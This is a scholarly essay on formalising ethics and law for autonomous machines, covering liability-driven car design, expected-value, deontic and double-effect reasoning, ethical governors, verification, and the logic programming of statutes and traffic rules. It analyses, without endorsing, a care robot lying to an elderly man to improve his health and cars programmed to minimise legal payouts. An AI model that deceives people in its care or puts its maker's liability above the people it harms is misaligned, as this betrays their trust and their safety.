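In *Amoral Machines*, Bryan Casey (2017) predicts that firms will deliberately build machines that act like the bad man. He thinks machine ethicists have overlooked that law, not morality, determines who pays for an injury. He therefore expects companies that want to maximise profits to design machines that keep the expected cost of liability low.

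In Casey's example, teenagers are playing a ball game when the ball bounces into the road. Five of them run after it from behind parked cars, into the path of an automated car that cannot stop in time. The car can either hit all five or swerve so sharply that it overturns with its one passenger inside. Suppose the compensation for each injured person would be the same amount, *c*.

Casey compares two legal systems. Under strict liability, the firm pays for any injury its car causes, whoever was at fault. In the other, the firm has a defence of contributory negligence, so it owes nothing to victims whose own carelessness contributed to the accident.

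| Legal system | Cost of hitting the five | Cost of swerving | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 5*c* | *c* | Swerve |
| Contributory negligence as a defence | 0 | *c* | Do not swerve |

The two situations are morally identical, but the firm's cheapest program does opposite things in them.

When the outcome is uncertain, the program would multiply each possible cost by its probability. Casey compares this with the American judge Learned Hand's test for negligence. If *P* is the probability of an accident, *L* the loss it would cause and *B* the burden of preventing it, a person who fails to take the precaution is negligent when *B* < *P* × *L*. Hand's *L* includes the loss to everyone. A firm that only wanted to save money would count only the part of the loss that a court would make it pay. In a system with contributory negligence, the injuries to the five teenagers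 would then add nothing to *L*.

Such a program would build the external perspective into the car, which would choose by predicting how a court would later assess its action. It would also treat damages as a price, a view not everyone accepts. Goldberg and Zipursky (2006), in *Seeing Tort Law from the Internal Point of View*, connect Holmes's view of legal duties with his view that the law of civil wrongs exists to shift losses from one person to another. Anyone who thinks instead that this law imposes real duties not to injure people will say that a firm that runs someone down and pays promptly has still breached its duty.

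Casey's evidence for his prediction is thin. He treats Tesla's decision to tie Autopilot's speed closely to the legal limit as profit prevailing over ethics, but the puzzled man would keep to the speed limit too. A better test would be a case in which obeying the law costs a manufacturer much more than breaking it.

Another of Casey's examples points partly the other way. In October 2016 a Mercedes executive, Christoph von Hugo, implied that the company's future cars would save their occupants even at the expense of pedestrians. The reaction was so hostile that within days Mercedes said he had been misquoted, though no court had made the company pay anything. Casey acknowledges that publicity, insurance and legal uncertainty complicate the calculation, but thinks they would make the machines' behaviour more nuanced rather than more ethical. He may be right about the motive. But a firm that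 has to worry about public outrage can't simply program its cars to minimise legal costs, and a jury that learned how a car had compared payouts might well award more.

Casey proposes that citizens change the law until the cheapest behaviour is also the best. This is good advice, but legislators who want to set the right incentives must still work out in advance what a good car would do when five teenagers run into the road.

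### What a programmer cannot leave open

Legislators therefore also decide in advance, so the two perspectives differ in more than timing. Judges often try to recover the earlier standpoint. In Hand's test, they have to consider how probable the accident was beforehand, even though they know it happened. Engineers can also learn from hindsight. The Ethics Commission wants manufacturers to keep watching the systems they have already delivered and to improve them where possible and reasonable.

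Unlike programmers, legislators can leave part of the decision to someone else. Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle beforehand what people must do, from standards, which leave much of that to be decided later. A speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour is a rule. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because the driver has to judge on the road what is reasonable, and if there is a crash, a court will judge it again. Even a rule may contain general words that leave an unforeseen case unsettled, a property called open texture. Standards are less likely than rules to produce bad results in unusual cases, but they make it harder for people to know in advance exactly what the law requires.

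Before a car can drive itself at a reasonable speed, its designers have to give it a way to work one out. The program might slow the car down in rain, near a school or when parked vehicles block the view, but the designers still have to choose how much each of these matters, or choose the human drivers from whom the car will learn. Either way, the car will drive at a definite speed on every wet street. A court may later find that speed unreasonable, and the designers can use that finding in the next version of the software.

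Designers also cannot avoid the decision by leaving the situation out of the program. If Kohler's driver freezes, the car continues straight, and people may blame fate for the result. An automated car with no special rule for the situation might brake in its lane, as it does for every obstacle, and the people straight ahead would then bear the risk. Casey quotes the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, who think that choosing not to program a response means knowingly giving up the responsibility to try to control such systems. Their argument is convincing when the designers know about the situation. If it never occurred to them, they have not made a choice, and the question is whether they should have thought of it.

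A judge can decide one case without ruling on the next, and a legislator can leave a hard case to the judge. The car's designers have to decide whatever the others leave open, because no one after them can settle what the car will do.

### Must legislators answer in advance?

The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair concludes that legislators should not let designers decide how cars respond in accidents where every option causes comparable harm. Under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, states must take reasonable precautions against deadly risks. If legislators say nothing about these accidents, manufacturers will decide, and Kirchmair does not think private companies are entitled to make life-and-death decisions for the public. Manufacturers also have little reason to raise the subject, since it doesn't help sell cars.

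Kirchmair argues that Kohler's and Welzel's answers cannot simply be copied into software, because their cases concern the punishment of an individual after the event, whereas society has to decide beforehand how automated cars should behave. He adds that a law for programs has to be much more precise than one for people, and must at some point contain numbers. He is disappointed that Germany's 2021 statute on autonomous driving leaves open whether a car should protect a larger group of people when doing so harms a smaller one.

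He also thinks the earlier standpoint can change what is right, apart from any difference in what people know. In court, the victims are particular people with their own histories, but when legislators write a general rule, nobody knows who the victims will be, so everyone may have reason to want a rule that reduces the overall danger.

The Ethics Commission makes a similar argument using the example of compulsory vaccination. Vaccination harms a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and the commission considers it in everyone's interest. On the same grounds, it thinks programming cars to reduce the number of victims could be acceptable if this lowered the risk equally for every road user. But it refuses to infer that a car may sacrifice one person to save several others, and its members did not fully agree. Equal benefit is also hard to achieve, because a cyclist and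 a passenger in a heavy car face different risks, and a rule that helps one may do little for the other.

Kirchmair argues convincingly against legislative silence, which leaves the choice to manufacturers without anyone having decided that they should make it. The argument that legislators must fix every answer themselves is less convincing, because they could instead require manufacturers to disclose their decision rules and give a public body the power to reject them. The commission suggests a milder approach, with public guidance for programming that an independent body would review. The reviewers would still have to approve a rule before the accident, knowing that a court may later wish the car had done something else.

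## How is a moral principle turned into a rule that a machine can compute?

Designers who have chosen a moral principle still have to write it in a form that a program can evaluate. Three top-down methods are adding up the value of an action's consequences, reasoning about duties in formal logic, and checking whether a harm is a means to a good end or only a side effect.

A single case is enough to compare them. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) imagine a care robot that has to get an elderly man, Mr. Smith, to exercise and eat well. He isn't interested, so the robot lies to him, saying it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. Mr. Smith believes it, exercises every day and becomes healthy.

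### Adding up the consequences

A consequentialist program gives each possible outcome of an action a value, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*, the expected value is

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* given *a*) × V(*o*)

The program chooses the action with the highest total.

Lindner and colleagues value Mr. Smith's false belief at −1, his good health at +5 and his bad health at −5. They treat the outcomes as certain, so lying scores −1 + 5 = 4 and not lying scores −5. The rule permits an action only if no alternative scores higher, so it permits the robot to lie and forbids it to be honest.

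A real robot could not be certain how Mr. Smith would respond. Suppose the lie gets him to exercise with probability *p*, and honest encouragement does so with probability *q*. A lie that works is worth 4, and a lie that fails is worth −6, since he is deceived and unhealthy. The expected value of lying is 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 6. The expected value of honesty is 5*q* − 5(1 − *q*), or 10*q* − 5. Lying has the higher expected value when *p* is greater than *q* + 0.1, so the robot should lie if this raises the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. If the designers had valued the false belief at −3 instead of −1, the lie would have to raise the chance by more than thirty points.

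The arithmetic is easy, but the designers have to supply almost everything that people might argue about. They decide which actions the program evaluates, which outcomes it counts and how far into the future, whose welfare matters, and how likely and how good or bad each outcome is. Lindner and colleagues' model leaves out what happens if Mr. Smith finds out that the robot lied. If he then ignored all its reminders, lying might well score lower than honesty.

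Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes how Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield gave a small humanoid robot a "consequence engine", a program that predicts the results of the robot's planned actions every few seconds. They encoded Asimov's three laws as negative values, with the largest penalty for breaking the first law. When the engine predicts a violation, it interrupts the plan and sets new goals that reduce the penalty. Nallur calls the robot's sense of ethics extremely fragile, because a small typing error in the values could reverse its priorities.

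Some people object to adding values up, even when the values are right. Fisher and colleagues discuss an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Nobody can free him without taking a World Cup match off the air for fifteen minutes, and the match will last another hour. Suppose a designer values Jones's hour of pain at −1,000 and each viewer's lost fifteen minutes at −0.001. The program will leave him there if more than a million people are watching. Other numbers would only change how large the audience has to be. A designer who thinks the audience should make no difference can express this in the formula only by giving the viewers' disappointment no value.

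### Reasoning about duties

Deontic logic is formal logic with operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. O(*A*) means that *A* is obligatory. *A* is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, written O(¬*A*), and permitted if its opposite is not obligatory. A designer who thinks robots must not lie can write O(¬*lie*). The program will then rule out the lie to Mr. Smith however much good it would do, so nobody has to put a value on his health.

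The difficulty comes with duties that apply only after the robot has failed in some other duty. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations, and Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 how much trouble they cause. Here is a version of his paradox for a hospital robot, where *d* means that the robot delivers a medicine and *a* means that it announces the delivery to the patient:

1. The robot ought to deliver the medicine: O(*d*).
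2. It ought to be that if the robot delivers the medicine, it announces this: O(*d* → *a*).
3. If the robot does not deliver the medicine, it ought not to announce it: ¬*d* → O(¬*a*).
4. The robot does not deliver the medicine: ¬*d*.

These are sensible instructions, and they seem perfectly consistent. A patient should know when medicine is coming and shouldn't expect it when it isn't. But standard deontic logic, the system in most introductions to the subject, derives a contradiction from them:

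- If the robot ought to deliver, and ought to announce if it delivers, then it ought to announce. So sentences 1 and 2 give O(*a*).
- Sentence 4 meets the condition in sentence 3, which gives O(¬*a*).
- An axiom of the system, known as D, states that nothing is obligatory if its opposite is obligatory too. O(*a*) and O(¬*a*) therefore cannot both be true.

In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a program reasoning this way could conclude that the robot ought to throw the medicine out of the window. Removing axiom D doesn't help, because a single conflict of duties would then make every action both obligatory and forbidden, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains.

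Rewriting the sentences doesn't help much either. A designer could change sentence 2 to *d* → O(*a*), but in this logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false, so the new version follows from the fact that the robot does not deliver. Changing sentence 3 to O(¬*d* → ¬*a*) makes it follow from sentence 1. Either change makes the rewritten instruction redundant, when it should add something to the others. The new version of sentence 2 also lets the program combine the two remaining duties and reach the odd conclusion that the robot ought to deliver the medicine without announcing it.

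The problem arises because standard deontic logic defines obligations by what happens in ideal situations, where the robot fulfils all its duties. The robot delivers the medicine and announces it in every such situation, so these situations don't show what it should do after failing to deliver it. Later logicians introduced a conditional obligation, O(*B*/*A*), which means that *B* is obligatory given *A*. They evaluate it by looking at the best situations in which *A* is true. The hospital's instructions become O(*a*/*d*) and O(¬*a*/¬*d*), which don't conflict because they have different conditions.

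The program still needs to work out what the robot should do now. José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed in 2002 that a conditional obligation becomes an actual one when its condition is settled as true and the robot can still either comply or not. If it is settled that the robot will not deliver, its actual obligation is not to announce a delivery. The robot still has an ideal obligation to deliver and announce, so the program can record that it has violated a duty.

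The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which of these obligations is supposed to guide action. This matters to a programmer because the robot can't both announce the medicine and stay silent. The encyclopedia suggests that the two are ordinary obligations in force at different times. The robot ought to deliver and announce as long as it can, and once it is settled that it won't deliver, it ought to keep quiet. A robot with a clock can follow this if its designers have decided when a late delivery counts as a failed one.

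Researchers are now actively developing logics that combine obligation with time. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes one by Priya and Rao, who used automated theorem proving to test it on loan-prediction systems and on COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend.

### Side effects and means

The principle of double effect comes from Catholic theology and deals with actions that have both good and bad consequences. HERA, which stands for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that can check it. In HERA's version, an action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

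1. The action itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent does not intend any bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones.

The program can check all of these except the fourth by looking up the values and intentions that the designers have entered. To check the fourth, it needs a causal model, in which each consequence is a true-or-false variable with an equation showing what it depends on. In Mr. Smith's case, the lie causes his false belief, the belief motivates him, the motivation makes him exercise, and the exercise makes him healthy.

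The program then leaves the lie in place, directly sets the false belief to "false" and recalculates everything that depends on it. Mr. Smith is no longer motivated, doesn't exercise and isn't healthy. His health therefore depends on the false belief, which makes the belief a means, so HERA forbids the lie. The lie meets the other four conditions. If the designers had given the negative value to lying itself rather than to the false belief, the lie would have failed the first condition instead.

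The same test permits a bystander to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If the program sets that one person's death to "false", the five still survive, so the death is only a side effect.

In another of Lindner and colleagues' examples, an overloaded boat is about to sink, and the crew can save three passengers by throwing the heaviest person overboard. HERA permits this because it counts something as an effect of an action only if it would not have happened without the action, and the heaviest person would have drowned anyway. That may be acceptable in this case, but by the same test, if two robots each gave a patient a fatal dose of a drug, neither would have caused the death, because the other dose would have been enough. Lindner and colleagues mention more elaborate definitions of causation but do not think their examples need them.

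Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a richer logic that includes time and has operators for what an agent knows, believes and intends. They require the benefit to exceed the harm by a set amount, and they use a different test for whether the harm is a means to the good effect. Their program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm. If the good effect no longer follows from the remaining statements, the harm counts as a means.

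They tried this on two trolley cases in which two people are in danger and saving them would kill a third. In one, the agent switches the trolley to the third person's track, and in the other it pushes that person in front of the trolley. Each death had a value of −1, and the benefit had to exceed the harm by more than 0.5. A theorem prover found that switching met all the conditions and that pushing failed only the one about means. The logical checks for both cases took little more than a second in total.

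Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their test is imperfect when the good and bad effects involve the same object, as often happens in medicine. For example, an injection may sting a patient and cure her. If the program deletes every statement about the patient, the cure disappears, so the sting would apparently count as a means to the cure. HERA handles this case correctly because it can set the sting to "false" without changing the cure.

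Both systems also need information about what the machine intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two automated cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with the principle. The program can't always infer an intention from the values it has, since most people would value winning a million dollars without intending to win it. If designers can't inspect a system's intentions, they could ask it to report them, but they would have to rely on its honesty.

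### Where the methods disagree

In Mr. Smith's case, the duty not to lie and the principle of double effect both forbid what the expected-value rule requires. With a small change to the case, all three give different results. Suppose the robot instead plays dance music, which gets Mr. Smith moving. The robot can predict that he will also wrongly think his daughter is visiting, because she is usually the one who plays it. The values stay the same, and the designers have written the duty as a strict ban on causing false beliefs.

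| Method | Lying about the junkyard | Playing the music |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | Required | Required |
| Strict duty not to cause false beliefs | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Forbidden | Permitted |

The music would still work if Mr. Smith knew that his daughter was at home, so his false belief is a side effect. The expected-value rule treats the two actions alike because they have the same consequences, and the strict duty does so because each causes a false belief. Only the principle of double effect takes into account how the false belief is connected to his health.

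This disagreement is hard to avoid by putting everything into the values. If a lie had a value of −1,000, an expected-value program would hardly ever tell one, but it would still tell one lie to prevent two others. To stop this, the designer would have to count the robot's own lies as worse than anyone else's, and perhaps its present lies as worse than its future ones. Fisher and colleagues report on a seminar whose participants concluded that some duties fit into this format only if one stretches the meaning of "consequence". The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List have proposed a more flexible format, in which the designer specifies which properties of an action matter in a given context, such as whether it breaks a promise, and then ranks combinations of those properties.

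None of this is a complete formal version of common-sense morality, which Fisher and colleagues say nobody has. Partly for this reason, HERA's designers include several principles, so that a robot can pause and ask a person when the principles conflict.

### A planner and an ethical layer

Engineers usually put a moral principle in a separate ethical layer of a robot's software rather than build the whole robot around it. Another part of the software, the planner, proposes actions that would achieve the robot's goal, and the ethical layer vetoes or ranks them. People can inspect and test the layer on its own, and can add one to an existing machine.

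A well-known ethical layer is the governor that the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed for armed military robots, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It turns the robot's sensor data into simple statements, for example that the target is close to a cultural landmark. It then checks these against prohibitions from the laws of war and blocks the attack if any apply. It also blocks the attack unless the rules for the mission require it, and reports any possible violation to the operator.

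If an attack passes both checks, the governor looks for the way to carry it out that would do the least damage to everything except the target. Nallur doubts that any known governor could judge whether an attack is proportionate, meaning that its harm is not excessive for what it achieves. A computer can search for the least destructive option, but someone must first decide how much destruction the target is worth. Arkin's design also assumes that the robot will be able to tell combatants from civilians accurately enough.

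A veto works for a weapon because not firing is always an option, but an aircraft with failed brakes may damage something whatever it does. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues therefore designed an agent for unmanned aircraft that ranks plans instead of vetoing them. The designers give it a list of ethical concerns with a number for each, and a higher number means a more serious violation. The planner labels each plan with the concerns it might violate.

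In one of their scenarios, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up on the runway. A manned aircraft is crossing ahead, there are lights on both sides of the runway, and a member of the airport staff has wandered onto the ground to the right. The planner offers three routes:

| Route | What the aircraft risks, with its rank |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to itself (1), hitting airport hardware (2) |
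| Turn right | Damage to itself (1), hitting a person (3) |
| Continue straight on | Hitting the manned aircraft (4) |

The agent compares the most serious violation in each plan, so it turns left even though going straight on would violate only one concern. If two plans tie, it compares the remaining violations. In another scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and can land in a field with people in it, in a field with power lines or on an empty public road. Hitting people has rank 5, so the agent rejects that field. Both other options might damage critical infrastructure (rank 4), but landing among the power lines also risks hitting objects on the ground (rank 3), so the agent lands on the road.

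The ranking avoids some difficulties of adding up values, because no number of broken runway lights can outweigh a person. But Dennis and colleagues record only whether a plan risks violating a concern, not how likely or how bad the violation would be, so the agent would accept near-certain damage to a power line to avoid a tiny risk of hitting someone. An expected-value rule would account for the difference in probability, but would need numerical probabilities.

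The ranking also differs from the logic of contrary-to-duty obligations. The hospital robot's duty to keep quiet applied only after it had failed to deliver, whereas all the aircraft's concerns apply all the time. The ranking is simpler, but it can't represent a duty to make up for what the agent has done, such as reporting a broken light.

The agent uses the ranking only when it has no suitable plan or its plan isn't working. The ethical layer then takes over. Otherwise the agent follows its ordinary plans, which the developers assume are acceptable and have already checked against the Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots follow. For instance, if an unknown aircraft approaches head-on, the rules require the agent to turn right. If the aircraft keeps coming after that turn, the agent can break the rule and turn left.

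### What formal verification proves

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. One method, model checking, checks every possible run of a program for violations of the specification. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* reports such a check of the agent in the case of the approaching aircraft. In the check, the aircraft could appear or disappear at any moment. For each concern, the checker proved that whenever the agent chose a plan that violated that concern, every plan the agent hadn't yet tried violated something at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states of the model and took 21 to 25 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

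This is better evidence than a series of successful test flights, because it covers every order in which the plans might fail. The checker also examines the actual program rather than a simplified description of it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes that engineers run the check beforehand, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a similar proof for a robot that tries to keep a person away from danger. The robot's ethical layer ranks two or three possible tasks by Asimov's laws. The checker tried every possible combination of task rankings under each law. It proved, for example, that the robot chooses a task that violates the third law only if every other task violates the first or second.

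In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) prove that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". "Most ethical" means highest in the ranking that the designers supplied. The proof can succeed even if the ranking and the beliefs are wrong.

The earlier paper on the aircraft illustrates this, apparently by accident. The code it prints for the brake failure ranks the violations in the opposite order from the text, so hitting the manned aircraft counts as the least serious. An agent with that ranking would continue straight towards the other aircraft, and a model checker could prove that it had chosen correctly according to that ranking. Nallur's worry about typing errors in values also applies to rankings.

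To catch such mistakes, designers can also check the agent's choices in situations where people agree on the right answer. In Dennis and Fisher's example of an emergency landing, the checker went through every combination of four landing sites and confirmed that the aircraft would use a public road only if no empty field was available. If the ranks had been reversed, a check like this would probably have failed. But somebody has to think of the situation first and know what the machine should do in it.

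A bad norm can be hard to notice by reading it, as a smart-home program described by Dennis and Fisher shows. When a fire breaks out at night, the house can tell the occupants to leave, but they can't find their way out unless it also turns on the lights. The developers gave the occupants' safety a value of +10 and the lights a value of −1, because lights use electricity. They used the principle of double effect, and the program did not evacuate the house. The lights were both a bad consequence and a means to the occupants' safety, so turning them on failed the principle's fourth condition. Each number looks reasonable, and anyone asked to approve them might have done so.

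Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of having the lights on. The occupants need the light to escape but don't need the electricity bill, so the bad consequence becomes a side effect and the program permits the evacuation. This is surely the right result, but the same approach would lead HERA to permit the lie to Mr. Smith. A designer could call Mr. Smith's belief about the junkyard neutral and list "being deceived" as a separate bad consequence of it. The belief would still motivate him, but the deception would become a side effect. Whether a harm counts as a means can therefore depend on how the designer divides up the consequences, and the logic doesn't determine which division is right. The developers who first built the smart-home program could not agree on how to fix it.

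The agent's beliefs can also be wrong, because it relies on the planner to label each plan with the concerns that plan might violate. If the planner doesn't detect the people in the field, the aircraft may land on them even though the proof is valid. The original experiments had no general planner to test, because Dennis and colleagues wrote the plans and labels by hand for each scenario.

Nallur criticises Dennis and colleagues' method for assuming that the designers have foreseen the context and that only one plan could apply. The complaint about plans seems mistaken, since the agent's purpose is to choose among several. The complaint about context is fair, and Dennis and colleagues make it themselves. Their agent has a separate ranking of concerns for each phase of flight, such as taxiing or landing, and they assume that it is always in exactly one phase and that the designers know all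 the phases. If two phases overlapped, each ranking might include a concern that the other left out, and the agent could not determine which concern was more serious.

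## How is a law turned into a rule that a machine can follow?

Legislators have already written down the law's norms, so designers who want a machine to obey the law don't have to invent them. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) tested how much this helps. In the summer of 1983, Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into a simple form of logic without expert legal help. The programming language Prolog can run such logic directly, so the translation was also a working program.

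### A statute as a logic program

Section 1(1) of the Act concerns people born in the United Kingdom after it came into force on 1 January 1983. They are British citizens if, when they are born, either parent is a British citizen or is settled in the country. Slightly simplified, the program's version is that a person acquires citizenship under section 1(1) on a certain date if:

1. the person was born in the United Kingdom,
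2. the date is the person's date of birth,
3. the date is no earlier than 1 January 1983, and
4. the person has a parent who qualifies on that date.

Two more rules define a qualifying parent, one for citizens and one for settled people. Other rules define the terms in those rules, until only plain facts remain.

To find out whether a baby called Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984, the program starts from the conclusion and searches for rules that would establish it. It then searches for rules or facts that would satisfy each rule's conditions, and prompts the user when it finds none. In the published example, the user answers that Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983 and that William is his father. William had been a "citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies" with the right to live in Britain, and section 11 made such people British citizens when the Act came into force.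 So Peter is a citizen, and the program can show every rule it used.

The program can't decide what vague words mean, and the Act doesn't define conditions such as good character and sufficient knowledge of English. Sergot and colleagues let the program assume that these conditions hold and state them in its answer, so it might report that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. They treated ministerial discretion similarly. Where the Act lets a minister extend a twelve-month period to six years in special circumstances, the program has one rule for ordinary cases and another for cases in which the minister has agreed, but it can't work out whether the minister should agree.

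Translating the Act also required the programmers to make some legal decisions. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the country as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise, but the child's date of birth may be unknown. The programmers made such children citizens from the day they are found, although they thought the Act implied the day of birth. The difference is small, but a user who sees only the program's answer would not notice that the programmers had made this choice.

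A conditional answer is still useful to an official, who takes the external perspective on one person's case and can look into Peter's character later. But an automated car can't use the answer that its distance from the car ahead is legal if that distance is sufficient.

### Vehicles in the park

Better drafting would not remove all the vagueness. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, explained why with a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart thought that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. This is the open texture that makes rules hard to program. Logic can't settle the debatable cases, because it can show that the rule forbids roller skates only by assuming that roller skates are vehicles,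 which is the point in dispute. Somebody has to take responsibility for deciding, and Hart accepted that a good decision seems to depend on some idea of what the law ought to be.

A park keeper can wait until a skater turns up to decide whether roller skates count as vehicles, but the designers of a knee-high delivery robot have to decide whether the robot itself is a vehicle before it reaches the gate. They could program it to stop and ask whenever a case looks doubtful, which would deal with much of what Hart called the penumbra, the cases where it is unclear whether a rule applies.

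The legal philosopher Lon Fuller's reply to Hart is more troubling for designers. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined that local patriots want to mount a fully working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park. Opponents who think it an eyesore cite the rule against vehicles. Schauer (2008) points out in *Vehicles in the Park* that this challenges Hart's core rather than his penumbra. A truck is a vehicle by any ordinary definition, yet it's not obvious that the rule should exclude this one. Fuller thought even the easy cases are easy only because we can see what the rule is for. A noisy car, for example, must be kept out whether the rule is meant to protect quiet or the safety of people walking.

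Fuller also imagined a law that fines people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. The police bring two men to court. One had nodded off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. The other had settled down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrested him before he fell asleep. Fuller suggested that a judge could fine the second man and release the first while staying faithful to the law. A program with a perfect sleep detector would do the opposite. It would also have no reason to ask for help, since it is clear in both cases whether the man was asleep.

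Programming a machine to follow the rule's purpose, by excluding whatever is noisy or dangerous, would give it a different rule. That rule might admit a slow electric car and exclude a brass band, and "dangerous" also has borderline cases. Fuller was probably right that people use purpose even in easy cases, but this doesn't give a programmer a definition to replace "vehicle".

### Exceptions that someone has to list

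Lawmakers themselves deal with many awkward cases by stating a general rule and listing exceptions to it. Its counterpart in logic is a defeasible rule, which holds unless a stated or stronger exception applies. For the park, a programmer might write:

- A thing may not enter if it is a vehicle and is not exempt.
- A thing is exempt if it is an ambulance answering a call.

If the program is told only that a vehicle is at the gate, it concludes that the vehicle may not enter. If it is then told that the vehicle is an ambulance on a call, it withdraws the conclusion. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add more.

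Sergot and colleagues used this method for section 11 of the Nationality Act, which lists people who do not become citizens under it. The program tries every way of proving that a person is on the list, and if all of them fail, it treats the person as not on it. This is called negation as failure. It is justified if anything the program can't prove can be assumed false, which is reasonable when a statute lists every exception. But Sergot and colleagues warn that it is notoriously difficult to find all the laws that might affect a case.

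The method can go wrong with the abandoned newborn. The child is a citizen unless someone shows that neither parent qualifies. If the program treats its failure to find a qualifying parent as proof that there is none, it denies citizenship to a child whose parents are unknown, the very case the provision is meant to cover. Sergot and colleagues avoided this by making the program ask the user whether the parents were known *not* to qualify. Similarly, a gate should not treat its failure to detect flashing lights as proof that a vehicle isn't an ambulance.

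The program can apply only the exceptions that somebody has given it, even if it has all the facts. Fuller's truck is a vehicle and isn't on the list of exceptions, so the gate stays shut. The town council can add war memorials to the list, but only after somebody has thought of them. A general exception for vehicles that don't defeat the rule's purpose would cover the truck, but the program would then need to work out the purpose, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary.

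### Traffic law in temporal logic

Traffic law is a more promising subject, because much of it concerns things a car can measure. Many traffic rules are about the order of events, so researchers write them in temporal logic, which has operators for ideas such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, give German rules for dual carriageways the form

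always (premise → conclusion)

and put each exception into the premise with a "not" in front. For example, drivers must not pass other vehicles on the right, *unless* traffic is dense, the road is in a built-up area or the driver is in an acceleration lane, among other exceptions.

The law's words still need definitions. German law, for example, allows drivers to overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the vehicle they are passing. Courts have held that for trucks this means at least 10 km/h faster, and Esterle and colleagues use the same figure for cars because they found no other. They also found two rules that appear to contradict each other. Traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway has right of way, but when a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let vehicles in one at a time. The regulations don't state that the second rule is an exception to the first.

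In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues combine German statutes with the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. Before writing formulas, they restate each rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers can check it. Using both court decisions and lawyers' feedback is sensible but apparently unusual. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff later listed similar projects and found only two that had considered both.

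### How far is a sufficient distance?

German law generally requires drivers to keep far enough behind another vehicle to stop safely even if it suddenly slows down or stops. Maierhofer and colleagues turn this into a distance in metres.

A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* stops after *v*²/(2*a*). The car behind also covers some ground before its brakes take effect. If *v*ᵣ is the speed of the rear car, *v*_f the speed of the front car and *t* the delay, and both cars brake equally hard, the gap has to be greater than

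*d* = *v*ᵣ*t* + *v*ᵣ²/(2*a*) − *v*_f²/(2*a*)

Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the front car at 25. If the rear car takes half a second to react and both cars brake at 8 m/s², the rear car travels 15 metres before it brakes and 56 metres while braking. The front car travels 39 metres before it stops, so the gap has to be about 32 metres.

An engineer can program a computer to check this many times a second. But changing the assumed delay and braking gives very different results for the same two cars. Maierhofer and colleagues assume a shorter delay and stronger brakes. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (2016), assume that an automated car reacts instantly, and take their braking figure from the tyre friction values that crash investigators use for dry roads.

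| Assumptions | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Rizaldi and colleagues: no delay, both cars brake at 7.84 m/s² | 18 m |
| Maierhofer and colleagues: delay of 0.3 s, rear car brakes at 10 m/s², front car at 10.5 m/s² | 24 m |
| Delay of 0.5 s, both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 32 m |
| The same on a slippery road, where both cars brake at 4 m/s² | 49 m |
| Delay of 0.5 s, rear car brakes at 8 m/s², front car stops dead | 71 m |

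These are partly legal choices. The law doesn't specify how strong a car's brakes are or whether a driver must allow for worn tyres. If the cars in the second row could brake only as hard as those in the first, 24 metres would be about two metres too short.

The last row depends on what "suddenly stops" means. A car that runs into a stationary lorry stops in a much shorter distance than it would by braking. If the law covers that case, the rear car needs more than twice the room the usual formula gives it. The formula assumes that the law covers only braking, which is plausible, but a court might disagree.

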